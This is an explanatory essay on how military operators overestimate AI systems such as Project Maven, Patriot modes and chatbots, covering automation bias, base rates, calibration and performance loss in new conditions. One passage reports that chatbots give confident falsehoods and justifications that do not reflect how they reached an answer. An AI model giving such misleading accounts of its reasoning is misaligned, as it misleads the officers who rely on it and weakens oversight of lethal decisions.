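# Operator expertise and the overestimation of military AI systems

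## Military AI systems, their operators and what overestimation means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in drone video, assemble lists of targets, draft reports and, in some weapons, choose what to fire at. In most of these uses, a person still acts on the system's output and must decide how far to rely on it. This is difficult because a wrong output often looks much like a right one. *Overestimation* is the belief that a system is more accurate than it is, or that it works in more conditions than it does. Sergeants who operate a system, generals and procurement officials can all overestimate it.

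The word *operator* covers anyone in a military who uses an AI system or acts on its output. A commander who approves a strike from a printed list is an operator in this sense, even if they have never used the software.

### Four kinds of system

Object-recognition software searches images or video for things such as vehicles and people and marks them for a human viewer. In the United States, the Pentagon's Project Maven trained such algorithms on large amounts of drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates their first use over Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in the Syrian village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor, who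 lost an arm, said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press; the US military rejected the claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but its detection did not show who was inside.

*Decision-support systems* give people assessments or recommendations and leave the decision to them. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven. It combines many data feeds and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Other armies have their own systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists very different uses for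 such systems, from mapping friendly and enemy forces to matching weapons to targets and forecasting whether a plan will succeed. It treats predictions of where a ballistic missile will land, which rest on physics and good data, as much more trustworthy than predictions of what an enemy will do.

Chatbots have spread furthest. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a plausible reply to whatever the user types. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, with Google's Gemini; ChatGPT and Grok joined it in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT version is for unclassified work with documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and describes the output of such models in general as "convincing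 but not always correct". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that an official told a conference in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number from another official, but on either count more than half the workforce has tried it. The department also plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to intelligence work.

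Some weapons select targets themselves. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US policy group, names several that have been in service for decades, including the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missile batteries, and loitering munitions of the Harpy type, which circle an area until they find something to strike. Patriot has several modes, described in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), that divide the work differently between crew and computer. With manual identification, a crew member examines each radar track (an object the radar is following) and labels it friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. With automatic identification, the computer does the labelling. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer also ranks the threats, and the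 crew fires. In automatic engagement, the computer fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless someone halts it. Patriot is older than modern machine learning, but studies of military AI often discuss it because its crews have long faced the problem that analysts and staff officers now face.

Newer target-recognition technology moves the human decision earlier. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes operators who define a set of permitted targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack. These operators therefore make most of their judgements before the weapon has found anything.

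### What each operator sees

An imagery analyst has both the video and the software's marks on it, and can look at what lies under a mark. The system may also attach a *confidence score* to an output, a number meant to indicate how likely the output is to be correct, but the score may not match how often such outputs are right. A Patriot crew sees less of the outside world. Its display shows labeled symbols, and the crew often has very little time. A staff officer who asks a chatbot for a summary gets finished prose, in which a sentence based on a document can read exactly like one that has no source.

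The commander who approves a target usually sees the least of the system but has the most say in the decision. By the time a proposed target arrives, an analyst has accepted a detection, a targeting team has merged it with other reports and somebody has written it up. The confidence score and the date of the image may have been lost along the way. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and what people or software did to it. Without it, a commander can hardly tell three independent sources from one source repeated three times. The analyst may therefore overestimate the detector, while the commander may overestimate the whole process, including the checks that other people are supposed to have done.

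### Relying too much and relying too little

The basic vocabulary comes from human-factors research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse*, relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, neglecting it or using it too little. Misuse in this sense involves no bad intent. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who had ignored the *base rate*, which is how common the thing being sought is among everything the system examines. If it is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore the detector.

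*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces *commission errors*, in which someone acts on wrong machine advice, and *omission errors*, in which someone misses something because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates both with examples from aviation. Pilots in a simulator made a commission error when they followed an automated checklist's wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, even though their other instruments contradicted it. A pilot makes an omission error by failing to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows, because the autopilot gave no alert. The military equivalent of an omission error is an analyst who never looks at one corner of the frame because the software marked nothing there.

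The same philosophers distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the operator does not look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The difference matters for any remedy, because more time and better habits might cure the weak form, but an operator who has seen the evidence and disregarded it holds a mistaken belief about the machine.

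Researchers disagree about how broadly to define automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term for cases where contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors by people with an unreasonable workload. Press reports said that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on some of the targets Lavender proposed. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt the reports and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. The narrow definition avoids blaming analysts who never had a chance to check. But the broader one is more useful for studying how militaries come to act on wrong outputs, because they can also do so when someone else has rushed the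 analyst.

The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting machine advice that one would have done better to follow. In an experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had West Point cadets and civilians identify aircraft with the help of advice, and sorted responses to the AI's advice into four outcomes.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | Correct use | Automation bias |
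| Operator rejected it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

The scheme is clear, but the experimenters acknowledge that it captures only commission errors. It also cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. Still, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice, which is a reason not to treat overreliance as the only danger. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report for the US Army, likewise noted that operators both under-use automated aids and rely on them too heavily.

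A single bad outcome does not show that anyone relied too much on a system. If a system is right 90 times in 100, an unaided crew is right 70 times, and the crew cannot tell which ten outputs are wrong, the crew does best by following every output, even though it will act on ten errors. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on a system as much as its real accuracy in the present conditions warrants. If enemy jamming cuts the system's accuracy to 60 in 100 while the crew's stays at 70, following every output becomes misuse.

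### Two harms

Overestimation can lead an operator to believe a wrong output. It can also lead someone to assign a system to a task or place for which it is unfit. People often conflate these two errors, which occur at different times and are frequently made by different people.

In an invented example, a brigade has software that finds military trucks in drone video. Its makers tested it over open desert, where 90% of the vehicles it flagged were military trucks. The software flags a civilian water tanker, and the analyst passes the flag on even though the water tank is clearly visible in the image. This is an example of the first harm, because using the software there was reasonable and a careful look would have caught the mistake.

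The brigade then moves to a rainy farming town, and an officer at its headquarters orders the software switched on because it worked well in the desert. Nobody has measured how well it works in the town, where only 40 of every 100 flags are right, partly because the streets look different and partly because military trucks are a smaller share of the traffic. This second harm began with the order, before the software had flagged anything, and the officer who gave the order may never see a flag.

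The second harm makes the first worse. If the analyst catches half of all wrong flags in both places, then out of every 100 flags, 5 wrong ones get through in the desert and 30 in the town, even though the analyst is no more careless than before. The real figure for the town would probably be higher, because an analyst who has learned that nine flags in ten are right has little reason to look hard at the next one, and rain and clutter also make the flags harder to check.

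A system's *tested conditions* are the tasks, places, weather, sensors and enemy behaviour for which someone has measured its performance. The move from desert to town took the system outside those conditions and caused a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Probasco and colleagues give a real example, in which a model trained to identify flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance fall after such a change.

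The limits of the tested conditions are especially hard to see with chatbots. Some early demonstrations of military products showed something close to an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle, all through ordinary conversation. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use such a system for tasks that nobody has validated. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use decision-support software. Someone with the authority to refuse would then decide whether the software is fit for a given use.

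Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse overlaps with the second harm but is not identical to it. A headquarters could use a system only under the conditions it was tested in and still leave the operator a job that few people do well, such as watching a nearly faultless machine for hours in case it makes a mistake.

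### What "human in the loop" describes

Militaries commonly answer such worries by pointing to a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with this quotation, which specifies who makes the decision but not what that person examines beforehand or for how long.

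To check a proposal, a person needs evidence besides the proposal, enough time and skill to weigh it, and the freedom to refuse. A procedure can require human approval without providing any of these. In the farming town, an officer who approved all 100 flags would send 60 wrong ones forward, even with a human in the loop every time. The approval log would not reveal the problem, because it records the same entry whether or not the officer considered the flag. Planting known errors among the proposals would show whether the officer was checking them.

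Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to prevent accidents. They quote a researcher who calls a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". Kahn, writing alone a year later, goes further and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. More human control can also reduce safety. Pilots of the Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

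US policy has nonetheless relied on this arrangement. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not decision support. It therefore applies to software that fires a missile but not to software that draws up a target list, even if the officer who approves the list never reads it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support receives limited scrutiny because of a flawed presumption about the human judgement that remains.

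## What operators need to know about a system

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, the declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". That wording sets a goal without specifying which facts a person must know.

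Probasco and colleagues tried to help commanders, who may not know how a system works internally or may have learned it too long ago. The title of their paper refers to King Croesus, who destroyed his own empire by attacking the Persians after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. Probasco and colleagues suggest that a commander ask about three areas: the system's scope, meaning what people should and should not use it for; its training data, and whether they support its conclusions; and the interaction between person and machine, including how the operator understands the output. CSET kept the same three areas in its later guide. They suit a commander who is deciding whether to deploy a system, but an analyst with one flagged vehicle on the screen needs more specific knowledge, some of it numerical.

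### The exact task

An operator should be able to state the exact task the software performs. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that calculates what ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. That task is clearly defined, so testers can test it thoroughly and users are unlikely to use the tool for something else. Software that rates the mood of social media posts is easier to misapply. If its makers tuned it to one dialect of Arabic, its ratings are a poor guide to social movements across the Middle East, although they will look the same on the screen. An operator who does not know the exact task may misinterpret the output, for instance by reading "vehicle" as "enemy vehicle".

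The word "AI" encourages people to treat different systems as if they were alike. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on the military debate, argues that criticisms of one type of system do not always apply to others, and that people should name the exact system they mean. The same is true of praise, since one system's good record is no evidence that another works well.

When a machine acts by itself, its operator also has to know what it will do next. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a convoy in which soldiers drive some trucks and software drives the rest. A soldier in one of the trucks needs to know what the software will do when it meets an obstacle.

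### Two error rates and the base rate

A detector's *miss rate* is the share of real targets that it fails to flag, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of everything else that it flags. Developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. Operators who do not know the miss rate may assume that an image with no flags contains no targets, and those who do not know the false-alarm rate may assume that every flag marks a real target.

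The chance that a particular alert is right depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how common the targets are. Suppose a detector finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. It examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. It flags 9 of the launchers and about 50 of the 990 other vehicles. The analyst therefore receives about 59 alerts, of which about 15% are right. An officer who took the 90% to be the chance that an alert was right would overestimate that chance by a factor of six.

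Now suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, examines 1,000 vehicles around a missile base, and a third of them are launchers. It flags 300 of the 333 launchers and about 33 of the 667 other vehicles, so about 90% of its alerts are right.

Bayes' formula gives the result for any mixture. If *d* is the share of launchers that the detector finds, *f* its false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

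P(launcher, given an alert) = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For the first group of vehicles this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. For the second it is 0.300 / (0.300 + 0.033), or about 0.90.

Operators can also update the odds without a computer, because an alert from this detector multiplies the odds of a launcher by *d*/*f*, which is 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. Odds of 1 to 2 become 18 to 2, or 9 to 1.

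| | 10 launchers in 1,000 vehicles | 333 launchers in 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles classified correctly | 95% | 93% |
| Alerts that are right | 15% | 90% |
| Unflagged vehicles that are launchers | about 1 in 940 | 1 in 20 |

The first row shows what a sales brochure would call accuracy. It is slightly higher for the group of vehicles in which most alerts are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would score even higher on that group, at 99%, but would be useless. Operators therefore cannot rely on a single accuracy figure. The last row matters to anyone who has to declare an area clear. Alerts are much more reliable around the missile base, but the absence of an alert is less reliable there.

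The two error rates come from testing, but the base rate has to come from intelligence about the enemy. Nobody will know it exactly, but a rough range is often enough. If between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 of the vehicles in an area are launchers, then between 2% and about half of the alerts are right, so every alert needs a second look. People are bad at this kind of reasoning without help. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the *base-rate fallacy*, the habit of ignoring how common a thing is when judging evidence for it. Vehicle counts, as in the example above, are probably easier for a busy crew to use than the formula.

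### What a confidence score means

A confidence score such as "launcher, 90%" comes from the model's internal arithmetic, though people naturally read it as a 90% chance of being right. In a neural network, it is typically the output of the last layer, rescaled so that the scores for all possible answers add up to 100%. To find out how often outputs with a given score are correct, testers have to group past outputs by score and compare each group with the truth. The table does this for 500 flags from an invented detector.

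| Score shown | Flags checked | Flags that were right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 57 | 57% | 3 points |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 8 points |
| 80% | 100 | 67 | 67% | 13 points |
| 90% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 18 points |

If the scores were well *calibrated*, about 80% of the flags scored at 80% would be right. This detector is overconfident, and most so at its highest scores. An officer who forwards every flag scored at 80% or more, expecting at least eight in ten to be right, will find that only seven in ten are. The scores are still somewhat useful because flags with higher scores are more likely to be right, so an analyst short of time can reasonably start with those scored at 90%.

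A common summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to the groups with more flags:

ECE = Σ (flags in group / all flags) × |share right − score|

The weighted average error here is (100 × 3 + 100 × 8 + 100 × 13 + 200 × 18) / 500, or 12 percentage points. This average doesn't show the direction of the error, so the table is more useful to an operator.

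People can learn to correct a misleading score if they find out quickly whether each output was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the system's score, and they learned the right answer after each judgement. With an overconfident system, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Some participants saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant a probable error, and 44% of them never adapted. Li and Steyvers also modified the formula above by replacing the machine's score with the share of outputs that people believed to be right. This version measures the users' calibration, and a military could calculate it for its own analysts.

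Soldiers rarely get such quick answers. A targeting team may wait days to learn what was in a vehicle, or never find out. It therefore depends on a calibration table made by others, and a table based on cases around the missile base would be wrong for open country, where launchers are rarer.

The wording of a score also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare the output "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version makes it natural to ask how many cases there were and how closely they resembled the present one.

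### The data and the typical failures

A system can correctly detect a launcher in a drone image even though the launcher has since driven away. Operators need to know where each piece of evidence came from and how often the system updates it, or they may approve a strike on an empty field. Probasco and colleagues point out that units with poor communications may not report their own positions accurately. They add that one platform can flood the system with data from a single sensor, which leads both people and software to give that source too much weight. An enemy may also feed the sensors false information.

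An average error rate can also hide frequent failures in one kind of case. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Konaev and colleagues report that, according to investigators, the software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but was much worse with pedestrians who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing away from a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. The military equivalent would be a detector that mistakes 5% of other vehicles for launchers overall, but makes that mistake with most water tankers. An analyst who knew only the average would report many tankers as launchers, not knowing to double-check vehicles with long cylindrical loads.

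Chatbots typically fail in a different way. They can state falsehoods confidently and give justifications that fit what the user expects but do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A staff officer who does not know this will take a well-argued paragraph as a sign that the conclusion is sound.

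### Checking an output, and stopping the system

An independent check uses evidence that would probably look different if the output were wrong. Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates as the first, also flags one of the vehicles in open country. If the two detectors make their mistakes on different vehicles, the odds of a launcher rise from 2:11 to about 36:11, a probability of 77%. But if both mistake water tankers for launchers, the second alert adds very little. Operators therefore need to know whether their second source has the same weaknesses as the first.

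Operators sometimes have no way to check a system's output. Participants in the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues could tell friend from enemy by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. In the harder rounds, the experimenters hid one of these features completely, so nobody could verify the advice by eye, and they left those rounds out of their count of automation bias. An analyst in that position can do little except report the output as unverified, which warns the next person in the chain.

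How well a system's explanation helps operators check its answer depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Working alone, they got 37% right. They got 50% right after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after seeing its explanation, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

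The same researchers got a better result with verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The model alone was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and people who also read its explanations scored 72.5%. This is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but cannot do the same with an explanation of a pattern of shapes. Even so, the people with explanations corrected fewer than half of the model's errors. Each condition had only 20 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Most image recognition resembles the shape puzzles more than the logic questions, which suggests that analysts should check the image again, or another sensor, before they spend time on the software's explanations.

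Finally, operators need to know who may reject a single output and who may switch off the whole system, since these are often different people. An analyst can reject ten flagged tankers in a row while the software keeps sending the same error to every other analyst in the brigade. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders keep any deployment reversible and adjust or end it when conditions change, much as they already adjust rules of engagement. That works only if the analyst knows whom to call about the errors and the unit can carry on without the software.

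### Whether telling people helps

Experiments only partly support the intuitive idea that people who know a system's limits will use it better. Behzad and colleagues, with US Army funding, asked 272 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000. An AI system that was right 80% of the time helped most of them.

| Help given | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
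| The answer, and the fact that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and a confidence score for each case | 82.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help, and only they beat the 80% that anyone could have scored by copying the AI every time. The general accuracy figure was of little use because it didn't show which answers to doubt. But the experimenters had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with misleadingly high figures, and people who saw those figures followed these errors more often than people who saw the answer alone. How much a score for each case helps therefore depends on how well it is calibrated.

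People may also be reassured simply by being given a number. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated target recognition system, found that people who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not. However, they trusted it no less when the rate was high than when it was low. This was somewhat reasonable, since the experimenters had kept overall reliability equal, but an operator should react to a high false-alarm rate when targets are rare.

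Warnings about specific weaknesses have had modest effects. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the assessment a great deal. Their ratings of individual cases differed somewhat from those of the group given the least information, though not on every measure. Showing people only examples of confident or unconfident outputs made no reliable difference. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, probably because participants never saw the true diagnoses, whereas Li and Steyvers told theirs the answer every time. The skin-lesion study measured how much people said they trusted the system, not whether they acted on its advice.

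General caution can make people rely less on all of a system's output, including what is correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people used a language model with one of three safeguards, such as a permanent disclaimer or highlighting of uncertain words. Each safeguard reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on it.

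The experiments used civilians on short tasks, and a trained analyst who works with one detector for months might well do better. Still, the results suggest that information about the case at hand, combined with prompt feedback on whether the output was right, helps operators more than a general accuracy figure or a standing warning.

### What each role needs

Each person in a brigade needs some of this knowledge in more depth than the rest, depending on the decisions they make and how long they have to make them.

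| Role | Needs to know personally | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | What each label means; typical confusions; how often each score has been right in this area; the age of the image; how to check it | How testers measured the error rates |
| Weapon crew | Both error rates in the current mode; what the system will do if nobody intervenes; which failures resemble an attack; how to stop it | Base-rate estimates and calibration tables, which staff can turn into simple rules beforehand |
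| Staff officer with a chatbot | Which tasks the unit has approved; which documents the model used and their dates; how to trace a sentence to its source; how the model invents things | How the model was trained |
| Commander | The task and tested conditions; both error rates; the local base rate; how many sources are independent; who checked the output and how; who may suspend the system | The design of the model and the calculation of its scores |

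Different people hold the facts a commander needs. The developer or tester has the error rates, the intelligence staff knows roughly how many launchers are in the area, and the analyst knows about the tankers. Unless somebody combines these facts, the commander may receive each one correctly and still not know that 85% of the alerts are wrong. Probasco and colleagues suggest that each unit appoint an AI safety officer, as units already do for weapons safety, and share performance data with people trained to evaluate it. They also suggest that an operator's qualification should match the role, with rigorous examinations where lives depend on the system.

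### How much a commander must understand

One view is that commanders need some understanding of the technology itself. Probasco and colleagues hold that responsible deployment requires a clear understanding of what modern machine-learning models can and cannot do. Tests cannot cover every situation that arises in war. A commander who knows that these models learn patterns from examples has a reason to distrust one in an unfamiliar setting before it fails there. That commander is also more likely to doubt claims such as one in a Russian statement, quoted in the same paper, that AI can eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation.

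The other view is that a commander needs to know only a system's measured performance and its limits. Commanders already rely on radars and medicines whose workings they could not explain, because others have established how often these work and when they fail. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, and an officer who has a little of it may overrate their own judgement.

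The West Point experiment gives this second view some support. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Among members of the public of similar age and education, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice from the AI.

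Kahn and colleagues interpreted the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration. But they varied the description of the adviser separately from the correctness of its advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The result shows that cadets pay attention to information about testing, but not that this improved their decisions. The finding about technical background is also weak evidence, because the quiz on AI knowledge had only two questions and cadets have not yet commanded anything.

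Some outputs have no measurable accuracy, which is a deeper difficulty for the second view. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust makes sense only where a right answer exists and somebody can know it. They imagine a hiker in a gathering storm who asks an AI system which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The recommendation was accurate, but length was the wrong criterion. Similarly, testers can count a system's errors in identifying launchers, because a vehicle either is one or is not, but whether a brigade should attack tonight depends on aims and enemy choices that no test set contains.

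The second view seems mostly right for detectors, and a commander who has the figures in the table above does not need a course in neural networks. For software that recommends plans, those figures may not exist. Commanders need fairly little technical understanding, but they need enough to ask whether a performance figure applies to the present place and enemy. If planning software comes with a claim of 90% accuracy, they also need to be able to ask what anyone could have counted to get that figure.

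## Using a system outside the conditions it was tested in

A performance figure describes how well a system worked on the images its testers used. The figure may not hold for different images, even if the software is unchanged.

### How a good test score misleads

Developers of a recognition system collect and label images, train a network on most of them and test it on the rest. This test exposes a network that has merely memorised its training images. But both sets usually come from the same flights, sensors and stretches of ground, so the network can pass by using a clue found only in those conditions.

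Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how strong such clues can be, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on new images from those scenes and on images from a factory, a city and woodland. In some runs Shaya blanked out the vehicle, and in others everything else.

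| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would score 2.5%, but in familiar scenes the network identified three in four vehicles from the background alone. In new scenes the background misled it, and hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Most of the drop in accuracy from familiar to new scenes remained, so the background explains only part of it. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. It relied more on the background and scored 16.8% on whole images from new scenes.

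The confidence score often does not fall along with the accuracy, even though operators might expect it to. A classifier's scores typically add up to 100% across the types of object it was trained to recognize, so an unfamiliar object can get a high score as the familiar type it most resembles, unless the developers added a "none of these" option. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training, so their average score overstates their accuracy. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network that read digits had a calibration error of about 1.5 percentage points on its original kinds of image and about 16 on a new kind. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a change in conditions can also leave a detector underconfident,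 and that the error may differ between classes of object.

To separate the possible causes, let *x* be the image and *y* what is really there. Snow changes P(*x* | *y*), what a tank looks like. Moving to an area with fewer tanks changes P(*y*), the base rate. Decoys lower P(*y* | *x*), the chance that something that looks like a tank is one. According to the work on radar detectors, outputs alone generally cannot determine accuracy in a new setting without further assumptions, such as an unchanged P(*y* | *x*). Somebody therefore has to check what was really there in a sample of cases.

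Correcting the scores is not enough either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of detectors for street scenes. In one, a detector was used on a different collection of driving images, and most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. A missed object gets no box and no score, so as the detector gets worse, an analyst may see fewer objects marked on the screen and assume that fewer are there.

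### Weather and terrain

Project Maven is the best-known military example of this problem, although most of the figures come from officials and reporters, not published tests. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the project's algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. She said that early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow.

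York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. The report gives no figure for soldiers in snow. People also find snow-covered tanks harder to see, so the gap between 84% and 30% overstates how much worse Maven was than soldiers under the same conditions.

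These numbers are out of date. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform as dramatically improved since 2024 but gives no new recognition rate. Manson was more reserved about ships. After a large effort from 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but still less accurately than anyone wanted. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray could interrupt tracking.

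More recently, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested one general-purpose image classifier on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they report that it was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. The sample was small, at 289 cropped images, but an average over the three videos would have been a poor guide to any one of them.

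### New sensors and unfamiliar equipment

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant, then for several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

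The case is often quoted, but it is weak evidence because Simpson gave no number of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Shaya's experiments tested the effect of the angle alone. A network trained on radar images taken from 15 degrees below the horizontal was right 88% of the time at that angle and 22% at 60 degrees. Adding more angles did not help when the total number of training images was held constant. Accuracy depended on how close the nearest training angle was to the one in use. An operator who knows the angles in the training data can therefore foresee some failures before a flight.

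Unfamiliar equipment causes a related failure. A military usually has many images of some vehicles and few of others, particularly an enemy's newest. Shaya simulated this by training the network on steep-angle images of all but a few vehicle types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9%, compared with 22% when no type had such images, because the network misidentified most of them as types it had been trained on at that angle. Adding images of familiar vehicles can thus make a detector worse at recognising unfamiliar ones. Battle damage can also make vehicles unfamiliar. Manson reported that in Ukraine the algorithms could not distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off from intact ones, so they could not be used to assess damage after a strike.

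### Deception

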